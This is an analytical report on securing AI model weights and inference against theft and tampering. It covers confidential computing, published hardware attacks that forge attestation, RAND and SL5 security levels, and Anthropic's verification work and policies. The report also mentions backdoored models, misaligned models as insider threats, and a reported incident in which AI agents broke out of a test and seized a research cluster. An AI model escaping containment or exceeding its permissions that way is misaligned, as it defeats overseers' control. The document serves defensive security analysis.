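Model signing lets outsiders verify a model only if they have its file. It is therefore useful for open models but doesn't directly help users of Claude or GPT, who never see the weights. It also doesn't protect users' data or keep the weights secret.

NVIDIA's confidential computing protects data and weights while the GPU is using them. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes the H100 as the first GPU to support it. The newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs, which matters for models too large for one GPU. The company that builds a service on this hardware decides what users can check.

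Cohere, a company that makes language models, sells a service of this kind called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that nobody who handles a request, including Cohere and the cloud provider, can read the prompt or the answer during inference. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that an attestation service run by Intel checks the machines, so the customer does not have to take Cohere's word. However, the stated goal is privacy, and a service could meet it while running a different model from the one the customer expects.

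Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute likewise aim to keep users' data from the companies that process it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027. It also argues that such clouds would protect weights, because stealing them would require breaking the same protections that guard users' prompts.

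NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives each party only the access it needs. An application developer, for example, should hold neither the model maker's keys nor unencrypted weights. This limits how many insiders could tamper with a model, even if no user checks an attestation report.

### What protection costs

A company might leave these features off because they slow the service down. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured the effect on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The chips calculated at 99.8% of their normal speed, but throughput when serving a language model fell by 13% to 27%. The slowdown came from moving data between the protected virtual machine and the GPU, where every transfer has to pass through an encrypted channel.

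At those rates, a company that needs 100 GPUs without protection would need between about 115 and 137 with it. The extra chips would be very expensive for a company that serves a frontier model on many thousands of them. But much of the loss comes from software that wasn't written for protected chips. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the gap in one test by changing a single setting, and cut the time to load one model from 287 seconds to 8.4. They work for Phala, a confidential-computing company, and most of their figures come from single runs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

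They also found that customers can't verify how the GPUs in a shared server are connected. When several customers share a server with eight linked GPUs, software on the host sets the routes between the GPUs, and a customer's attestation report covers neither the software nor the routes. A frontier model runs across many linked GPUs, so the cloud administrator still controls part of the system that serves it.

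### How researchers have broken the protection

Researchers have published at least five serious attacks on protected environments since late 2024. Four of them need, or can use, physical access to the server.

| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee lost | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Physical access, or certain kinds of privileged control | Integrity of AMD's protected virtual machines; trustworthy reports | AMD released a firmware fix |
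| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access | Secrecy and integrity on AMD; protection of Intel's SGX environments | Both called it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Secrecy of data in Intel's SGX environments | Intel called it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access | Secrecy of keys on Intel and AMD, including those that sign reports | Intel called it out of scope |
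| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the server's start-up software | Secrecy and integrity on AMD; trustworthy reports | AMD released firmware fixes |

BadRAM let an attacker change protected data. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying that, with less than $10 of equipment, they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine that AMD's technology protected. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity. The researchers verified that the fix works, according to SecurityWeek. The fix also added a field to the attestation report, so a customer can tell whether a server has been patched.

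Some of the same researchers then used an attack called Battering RAM to get around the fixes. Their hardware cost less than 50 euros, and KU Leuven, where several of them work, says the attack leaves no trace. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) accepts that the attack could compromise secrecy and integrity, but says AMD's published threat model does not cover it. SecurityWeek reports that Intel suggested a memory-encryption feature on some of its processors as additional protection. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can remove the weakness.

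Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. The hardware for WireTap and Battering RAM costs between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). WireTap is less relevant to AI chips than the other attacks because it targeted SGX, an Intel technology that protects individual programs, whereas NVIDIA's GPUs rely on a protected virtual machine.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that a newer attack by the WireTap researchers, also called TEE.fail, works on recent Xeon processors with DDR5 memory, so a cloud company can't escape the problem by replacing its older servers. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can extract the keys that sign attestation reports and use them to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, running AI workloads without any protected environment. The attack only reads data, but someone who holds a signing key can produce a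 convincing report for an unprotected machine and could then freely alter the model on it.

Fabricked may have been the most practical of the five attacks for a dishonest cloud administrator because it needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time, gave the host full read and write access to protected memory, and could make a malicious program pass as a trusted one. The administrator could therefore forge the attestation reports that customers relied on to protect them from the administrator. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about the attack in August 2025, and AMD published its guidance in April 2026.

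AMD has also patched a microcode vulnerability that it rated 7.2 out of 10, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*, which adds that researchers frequently find gaps in this technology. A study of Intel's TDX, called TDXRay, traced how protected virtual machines use memory. In its own document, also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says side channels of that kind are already known and outside its threat model.

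### Who can touch the server

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models because they assume someone else guards the building. For the largest cloud providers, that assumption is reasonable as far as outsiders are concerned. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at a Google data centre, and describes security at Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres as comparable.

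Those measures do much less against people who are supposed to be there. KU Leuven says an attacker could reach a motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff. According to the post that praises Google's guards, TEE.fail takes 15 minutes and $1,000 of equipment, which almost any technician could afford. Attestation therefore constrains a cloud company's remote administrators much more than it constrains the staff who replace broken parts.

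Physical security also varies between hosts. If a company buys capacity from many suppliers, as Anthropic does, any protection it gets from this hardware is only as strong as physical security at the least careful supplier. An attestation report shows that a genuine chip signed it, but not who has had physical access to that chip.

### The SL5 draft's view of current chips

The draft SL5 standard would require AI chips to prove their identity and configuration to a remote party who doesn't trust the host. Thiergart and colleagues conclude that current commercial chips don't meet this requirement. For example, they say Blackwell GPUs should control their own memory isolation and code checks, but these depend on a protected environment on the main processor. This dependence matters because a flaw in an AMD processor, such as those BadRAM and Fabricked exploit, can weaken the protection of an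 NVIDIA chip attached to it.

Their other objection is that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. For its two highest security levels, RAND already recommends protected environments that resist such attacks. Intel and AMD say their products do not offer this protection.

The draft also calls for tamper protection around the chip's memory, where data may be unencrypted. Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's chips encrypt this data. Hazy Research says the H100 encrypts all code and data on the GPU, whereas Yin and Wang say the GPU blocks access to its memory without encrypting the contents. Yin and Wang's explanation fits their measurements better, because encrypting every byte should have slowed the chip's own calculations, which hardly slowed at all.

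Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require customers to trust the main processor. But chip makers need years to add such features, so AI companies have to request them years in advance.

A company can connect a chip that has no built-in protection to a protected environment on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, partly because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

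### Anthropic's provable inference

Anthropic has also been working on a more direct test of whether an answer came from the approved weights. In April 2026 it set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes this as a way to sign a model's outputs so that anyone checking them can attribute them to a specific set of weights. The stated concern is that very sophisticated attackers might one day "infiltrate our systems and modify our models after we've trained them". In May, Anthropic postponed part of a companion project but kept the September date for this one.

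On 19 October Anthropic announced that it had broadly met the goal. The prototype runs on the service that answers real users and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all tokens that pass between its internal systems. The signing has caught one fault, which the company calls extremely rare and benign.

Signed tokens would help against an attack like Wiz's on Replicate's shared queue, because an attacker without the signing key could not validly sign an altered answer. Signing does not help if the attacker controls the server that produces the answer, because that server will sign whatever it produces. The check against the weights is therefore the more important half of the project.

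It's hard to judge how strong the check is. Anthropic has announced a working prototype but no figures for how many answers it checks, how small a change it can detect or how often it raises a false alarm. Token signing has caught one benign fault, which shows that it can detect a real error but is little evidence that it would catch a careful attacker. Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks "provable inference" suggests too narrow a method.

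For now, this is Anthropic's check on itself. It could expose a cloud administrator or an ordinary engineer who changed the weights but could not also change the checker. Customers receive no proof they can examine, so it does not independently protect them against senior staff who control both the weights and the checker.

### When the approved model is the problem

Even perfect attestation shows only that the approved model was loaded, and that model may already have been tampered with. If somebody planted a backdoor during training, or an executive secretly changed the model, the company would sign the altered weights, the hardware would measure the right program, and the user's check would succeed.

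Attestation can also miss changes made outside the weights. A system prompt normally reaches the model as input, so an attestation report covering only the loader and the weights would not reveal an edit like those made to Grok's system prompt. A company could include the prompt and the serving code in what the hardware measures, but it would then have to approve and publish a new measurement whenever it changed either, which may be several times a day on a busy service.

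Strong privacy protections can also make tampering harder to notice, because the company cannot rerun a random sample of users' conversations on a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs. It could run that comparison inside the protected environment and release only the result, but users would then have to trust one more program with their data.

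## The security levels that researchers and AI companies have proposed

No single safeguard stops every kind of tampering, so an AI company has to decide which attackers it wants to withstand and which measures that requires. RAND (2024) published a scale of security levels for this, and both Anthropic and a group drafting an industry standard now refer to it. RAND built the scale around the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and left integrity out of the study while calling it important. A level that protects a model well against theft may therefore protect it less well against alteration.

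### Five attackers and 38 methods

RAND defines each level by the kind of attacker it should usually defeat.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
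| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These classes are points on a continuum, and insiders are hard to place on it. A disgruntled engineer working alone with no budget may get closer to a running model than 100 outsiders with $10 million. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates, but it is probably much harder to stop an employee who deploys models from changing one.

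RAND also lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including stolen passwords, software flaws, bribed staff and compromised suppliers. It included a method if the researchers found that someone had used it in the real world, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. It also included a few newer methods because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge. The list covers only methods that could help someone copy the weights out, so it leaves out techniques useful only for altering them.

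The researchers then estimated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker by averaging experts' opinions and rounding the results. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most commented on fewer than half of the methods. Two of the 32 specialised in insider threats. Informed guesses are reasonable when the best attackers keep their methods secret, but the estimates are probably least reliable for insiders, who matter most for tampering during serving.

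Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below. Broadly, the two lowest levels require the precautions any careful business takes, such as strong logins and prompt software updates. At SL3, a company keeps weights in a few closely monitored places, lets staff use a model through interfaces that make copying difficult, and runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders. SL4 adds hardware-protected environments that resist physical attack. SL5 adds networks cut off from the internet and physical limits on how much data can leave.

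The case for those restricted interfaces is that most people who work with a model never need to read its weights freely. The argument applies even more strongly to tampering, because the weights of a released model should not change. Nobody needs permission to edit them, and only a few people need permission to replace them.

### What each safeguard does for integrity

Some of these measures protect a model against theft and tampering alike, while others do nothing against an attacker who sends no data out.

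| Safeguard | Against theft | Against tampering during serving |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong | None |
| Encryption of stored weights | Strong while the key stays secret | Weak unless the server also checks a signature |
| Fewer copies, and fewer people who can reach them | Strong | Strong for the master copy, weaker for the many copies a service needs |
| Interfaces that hide the weights | Strong | Depends on whether they allow changes to the weights, prompt or settings |
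| Signed code only | Useful | Strong, except against people who control the signing |
| Approval by two people | Useful if it covers copying | Useful if it covers deployment |
| Isolated network | Strong against remote attackers | Strong against remote attackers, weak against people inside |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Useful | Useful |

Encryption is the easiest of these measures to overestimate. It stops a thief from reading a stolen file, but an attacker who can write to the disk may not need to read the file to tamper with the model. If the loading program accepts any file that decrypts correctly, an attacker who also holds the key can substitute a different model.

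The value of approval by two people depends on how the system chooses the second person. Suppose 200 engineers can deploy models and two of them would alter one if they could. Without a second approver, either can act alone. If the system picks the approver at random, a dishonest engineer has a 1 in 199 chance of drawing the other dishonest one. If engineers pick their own approvers, the two can approve each other's changes. If colleagues approve one request in ten without reading it, a dishonest engineer's chance of getting a change approved rises to about 10%, even with random selection. Careless approval is therefore likely to be a bigger problem than conspiracy.

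Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule for access to weights that also requires a physical security key and a stated reason. Each permission expires automatically. The company requires extra reviews of some code changes and a cryptographic signature on every change in its most sensitive repositories. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but if an AI agent wrote the code, an AI reviewer may share its blind spots.

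By August 2026, Anthropic was listing ten security controls for its weights, according to the blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Two of them, the limits on outgoing data and the restrictions on where staff can store weights in the cloud, mainly prevent theft. The others also help against tampering, because they restrict who can get in, what software can run and how far an intruder can move, or help staff notice an intrusion. None of the ten directly checks whether a server is still using the approved weights. Anthropic's later prototype for verifying outputs is meant to fill that gap. The public version also redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how far to rely on any one of them.

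### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into requirements that a company could build to. Its draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, aims to protect integrity as well as confidentiality and availability, so it covers tampering, which RAND's study did not. About 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, among others, but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse the draft.

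This first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The draft puts everything on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to the weights for training, inference or research into how a model works. An enclave contains only the software it needs, and every program must pass tests and carry a valid signature before it can run there. AI models run their own experiments elsewhere on the network. This separation is sensible because, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and later took control of a research cluster.

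Signed code is probably the most useful of these measures against tampering, because an engineer would normally have to run a program to alter a model in memory. But the people who test and sign the code could still approve a malicious program, so the draft requires two people to authorise critical operations on protected models. It also calls for two people to be present when cleared staff work in the areas that hold the hardware.

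In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. Staff at the lowest level get basic checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, investigators interview the employee and people who know them. Monitoring becomes more intensive with each level, and some obligations continue after an employee leaves. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can come to a government security clearance, but leave open whether it is strong enough.

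Continuous monitoring may matter more than initial vetting. ByteDance blames its intern's alleged sabotage on a dispute over resources that arose at work, so no interview before he was hired could have revealed it. AI agents fit this system even less well. The draft treats a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions.

### Serving the public from an isolated network

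A public chatbot has to accept messages from the internet, so it can't run on a network with no outside connections. The SL5 network is meant for development, training and internal use. Its main intended user is a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

Internal use is still a form of serving. Tampering there could arguably do the most lasting harm, because an altered model could pass its flaws on to a successor it helps to train. The draft would protect the internal copy well.

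For a public service, the benefits are less direct. The company could keep a master copy in an enclave, where nobody outside can reach it, and use it to check the copies on its public servers. Signed code, dual authorisation and graded vetting would also be useful on those servers, whether or not the network is isolated.

But the public copies would be outside the enclave. A frontier model is far too large to send out within an enclave's limit on outgoing data, so under the draft's rules it would have to leave on encrypted drives. The company would then have to protect every step from the drive to the public servers, some of which may belong to a cloud partner. If the company instead let users' messages into the enclave, it would need a tightly controlled connection that the isolated network is designed to avoid.

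Isolation also makes training harder, because each enclave has to fit within one facility and companies increasingly train models across several. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that separate sites could exchange training updates once a day on physical drives. They also leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against the most capable states.

### Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans

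Several AI companies publish frameworks that match a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Outsiders have difficulty judging these promises when each company writes its own scale, and RAND hoped that a common one would help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company thinks every frontier developer should do from what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The two differ considerably on security.

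| When AI can... | Recommendation for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Guard against misuse and opportunistic theft of weights | Keep its 2025 protections or improve them |
| Replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons of that kind | Make it unlikely that even well-resourced groups could cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights; roughly SL4 | Apply protections at least as strong as today's to more uses |
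| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | The same against attackers backed by leading states, plus limits on malicious insiders | Finish ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish reports on risk |

Modified weights appear only in the second and third rows. In its published account of its current safeguards, Anthropic places its most capable models in the first row, where the recommendation on weights concerns theft. The industry therefore does not yet consider the stronger protection against tampering necessary.

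The recommendations for the third row go further on insiders than RAND's study or Anthropic's current security standard. Anthropic recommends that even malicious employees with the highest access should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe, including by modifying a model without permission. It says controls should constrain everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. This addresses Banerjee and Aarne's concern about executives, but only for catastrophic harm. It would probably not cover an executive who made a chatbot favour one political party.

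SL4 also looks too low for the third row. RAND defines SL4 as protection against the ordinary operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 as protection against their top-priority operations. A model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority. Anthropic qualifies its use of SL4 by saying that protection should match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, which could in practice require more than SL4. Anthropic also applies SL4 to modified weights, which RAND's study did not assess.

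Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one company paused to build better protections while others continued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development. Some of its commitments apply only if it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing the same. The collective-action problem is real, but the argument is weaker for measures such as hashing the weights that a server loads, which are far less burdensome than a pause and would not put a company behind its rivals.

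### Goals, dates and a change of mind about isolation

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets dated goals for some of the plans. The company calls these goals ambitious public targets, not firm commitments. By 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, and to use AI to search them for signs of trouble from human insiders and AI systems. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more of its own infrastructure.

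These dates look late compared with Anthropic's own forecast that AI might be able to automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but it does not list the broad programme of security improvements due in July among the things that should be ready. The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 is later still. If the forecast is right, the first models that need the strongest protection could arrive before anyone has built it.

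In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It moved staff to general security improvements and postponed the deadline for a first study of isolated networks, from May to September.

By October the company sounded more positive. It had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its staff and looked into the systems that would take longest to change. It had also listed the controls it needed and begun introducing them. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

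This is progress, but not yet evidence that a frontier company can work at SL5. The original plan for the prototype included matching physical security, which Anthropic did not focus on. A customer-facing inference system also needs some connection to the outside, so "isolated" may mean something much looser here than in the SL5 draft. The announcement does not define the term or give a figure for the lost productivity that the prototype was meant to measure.

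In February, Anthropic considered several other projects, including continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles and a trial in which everyone, even researchers, would use models through an interface instead of handling the raw weights. The trial would have tested directly whether a company could work with far fewer people able to change a model. Anthropic chose the isolated environment and the verification of outputs for this programme, though it may be pursuing the trial elsewhere.

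### Are cloud companies among the attackers?

If a company runs its models on other companies' machines, its security policy has to specify whether the host counts as a partner or a possible attacker. Anthropic's earlier policy was unclear on this point, which caused a public dispute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights. It covered corporate espionage teams but excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

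In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and a skilled team with that access could extract the weights. This would be corporate espionage, and the policy said Anthropic could withstand corporate espionage teams.

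Habryka thought this was unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He complained that Anthropic had promised something it could not deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions for the partners. He declined to discuss particular partnerships. He later pointed out that ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers.

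Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope, and said he had understood "insider" to include people at partner companies. Habryka objected that this reading would exempt thousands of data-centre workers and executives, when most readers would assume the word meant Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights, and that he did not know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. He thought the policy did cover attacks by partner staff who could reach the machines but had no such authorisation, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

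That clarification narrowed the exemption. If an unauthorised technician counts as an attacker, Anthropic's compliance depends on whether physical access is enough to steal the weights. Another participant argued that it is not, at least at Amazon, whose Nitro system gives its own staff no way to read customers' data and has passed an outside review. Habryka answered that hardware has a long history of failing against people with unrestricted physical access, and that Anthropic had itself co-published a paper on the further protections data centres would need.

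Habryka had the better case on the wording. The policy listed "internal employees" as one group and treated partners' environments under a separate heading, which suggests that insiders meant Anthropic's staff. On the technical question, the physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 support his general caution. But those attacks broke particular Intel and AMD protections, and nobody has publicly shown that a technician could take a frontier model from a partner's servers. Such an attempt also seems unlikely, because the host would risk criminal charges and its cloud business.

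The standard mentioned tampering with accounts and assets as a risk to address, but it measured success by whether attackers could steal the weights. Anthropic might still have met the standard if a cloud administrator had secretly changed Claude's answers without copying the weights. A dishonest host would also find some kinds of tampering easier than theft, since changing the routing or a system prompt requires no access to the weights.

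Anthropic required its hosts to have controls equivalent to its own. These controls include code review by several people, audit logs, protection against insiders and "integrity verification". Integrity verification is the most relevant to tampering, but the report does not specify whether it applies to the stored weights, the copy in memory or the surrounding software. A host that verified only the surrounding software could meet one reading of the requirement and still serve the wrong model.

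Version 3.4 does not restore the disputed list of attackers. For models that can automate research, it recommends that developers bound by a credible safety regime not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If such a regime covered Google, for instance, Anthropic could treat Google as a trusted host. But a regime that binds Google as a company would not necessarily stop one of its technicians from tampering with a model.

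According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic's August report says that weights will become harder to protect, partly because of new computing capacity at providers with uneven security.

### How much a published policy proves

A security policy is good evidence of what a company considers important, and employees and critics can hold the company to it. It is much weaker evidence of what happens on the servers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required safeguards against misuse from May 2025, yet the company's biological-weapons classifiers then blocked nothing in its contractors' traffic for eleven months. Such a departure from policy can happen without anyone at the company acting in bad faith.

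Anthropic can also change the policy. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged that the move away from hard commitments in February 2026 would upset some people. He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although readers could easily have thought it was binding. Critics consider the new version even weaker. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

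Looser commitments may nevertheless produce more honest reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since it would then have had to adopt very costly protections or even pause. A company that merely sets goals has less reason to hide a shortfall. Anthropic's statements about isolated networks fit this pattern, since it published its doubts and admitted neglecting physical security. Because a company has little to gain from inventing a weakness, these admissions are more convincing than Anthropic's judgement that it "broadly" achieved the goal.

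Anthropic's current policy includes several checks on what the company reports about itself. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches anonymously. An outside body reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its protections work. Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an external review of all or part of a report.

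The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still approve each Risk Report and decide whether its assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. This is normal corporate governance for most threats, but when the threat is tampering by an executive, a potential suspect helps to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside review would therefore be most valuable for that threat.

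Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would also produce a different kind of evidence. It counts the deliberate, malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, just like their theft. A company that discovered a maliciously altered model could therefore have an incident to report even if nobody had been hurt, whereas California's law requires a death or an injury. Anthropic's definition would not cover an unauthorised change to a system prompt.
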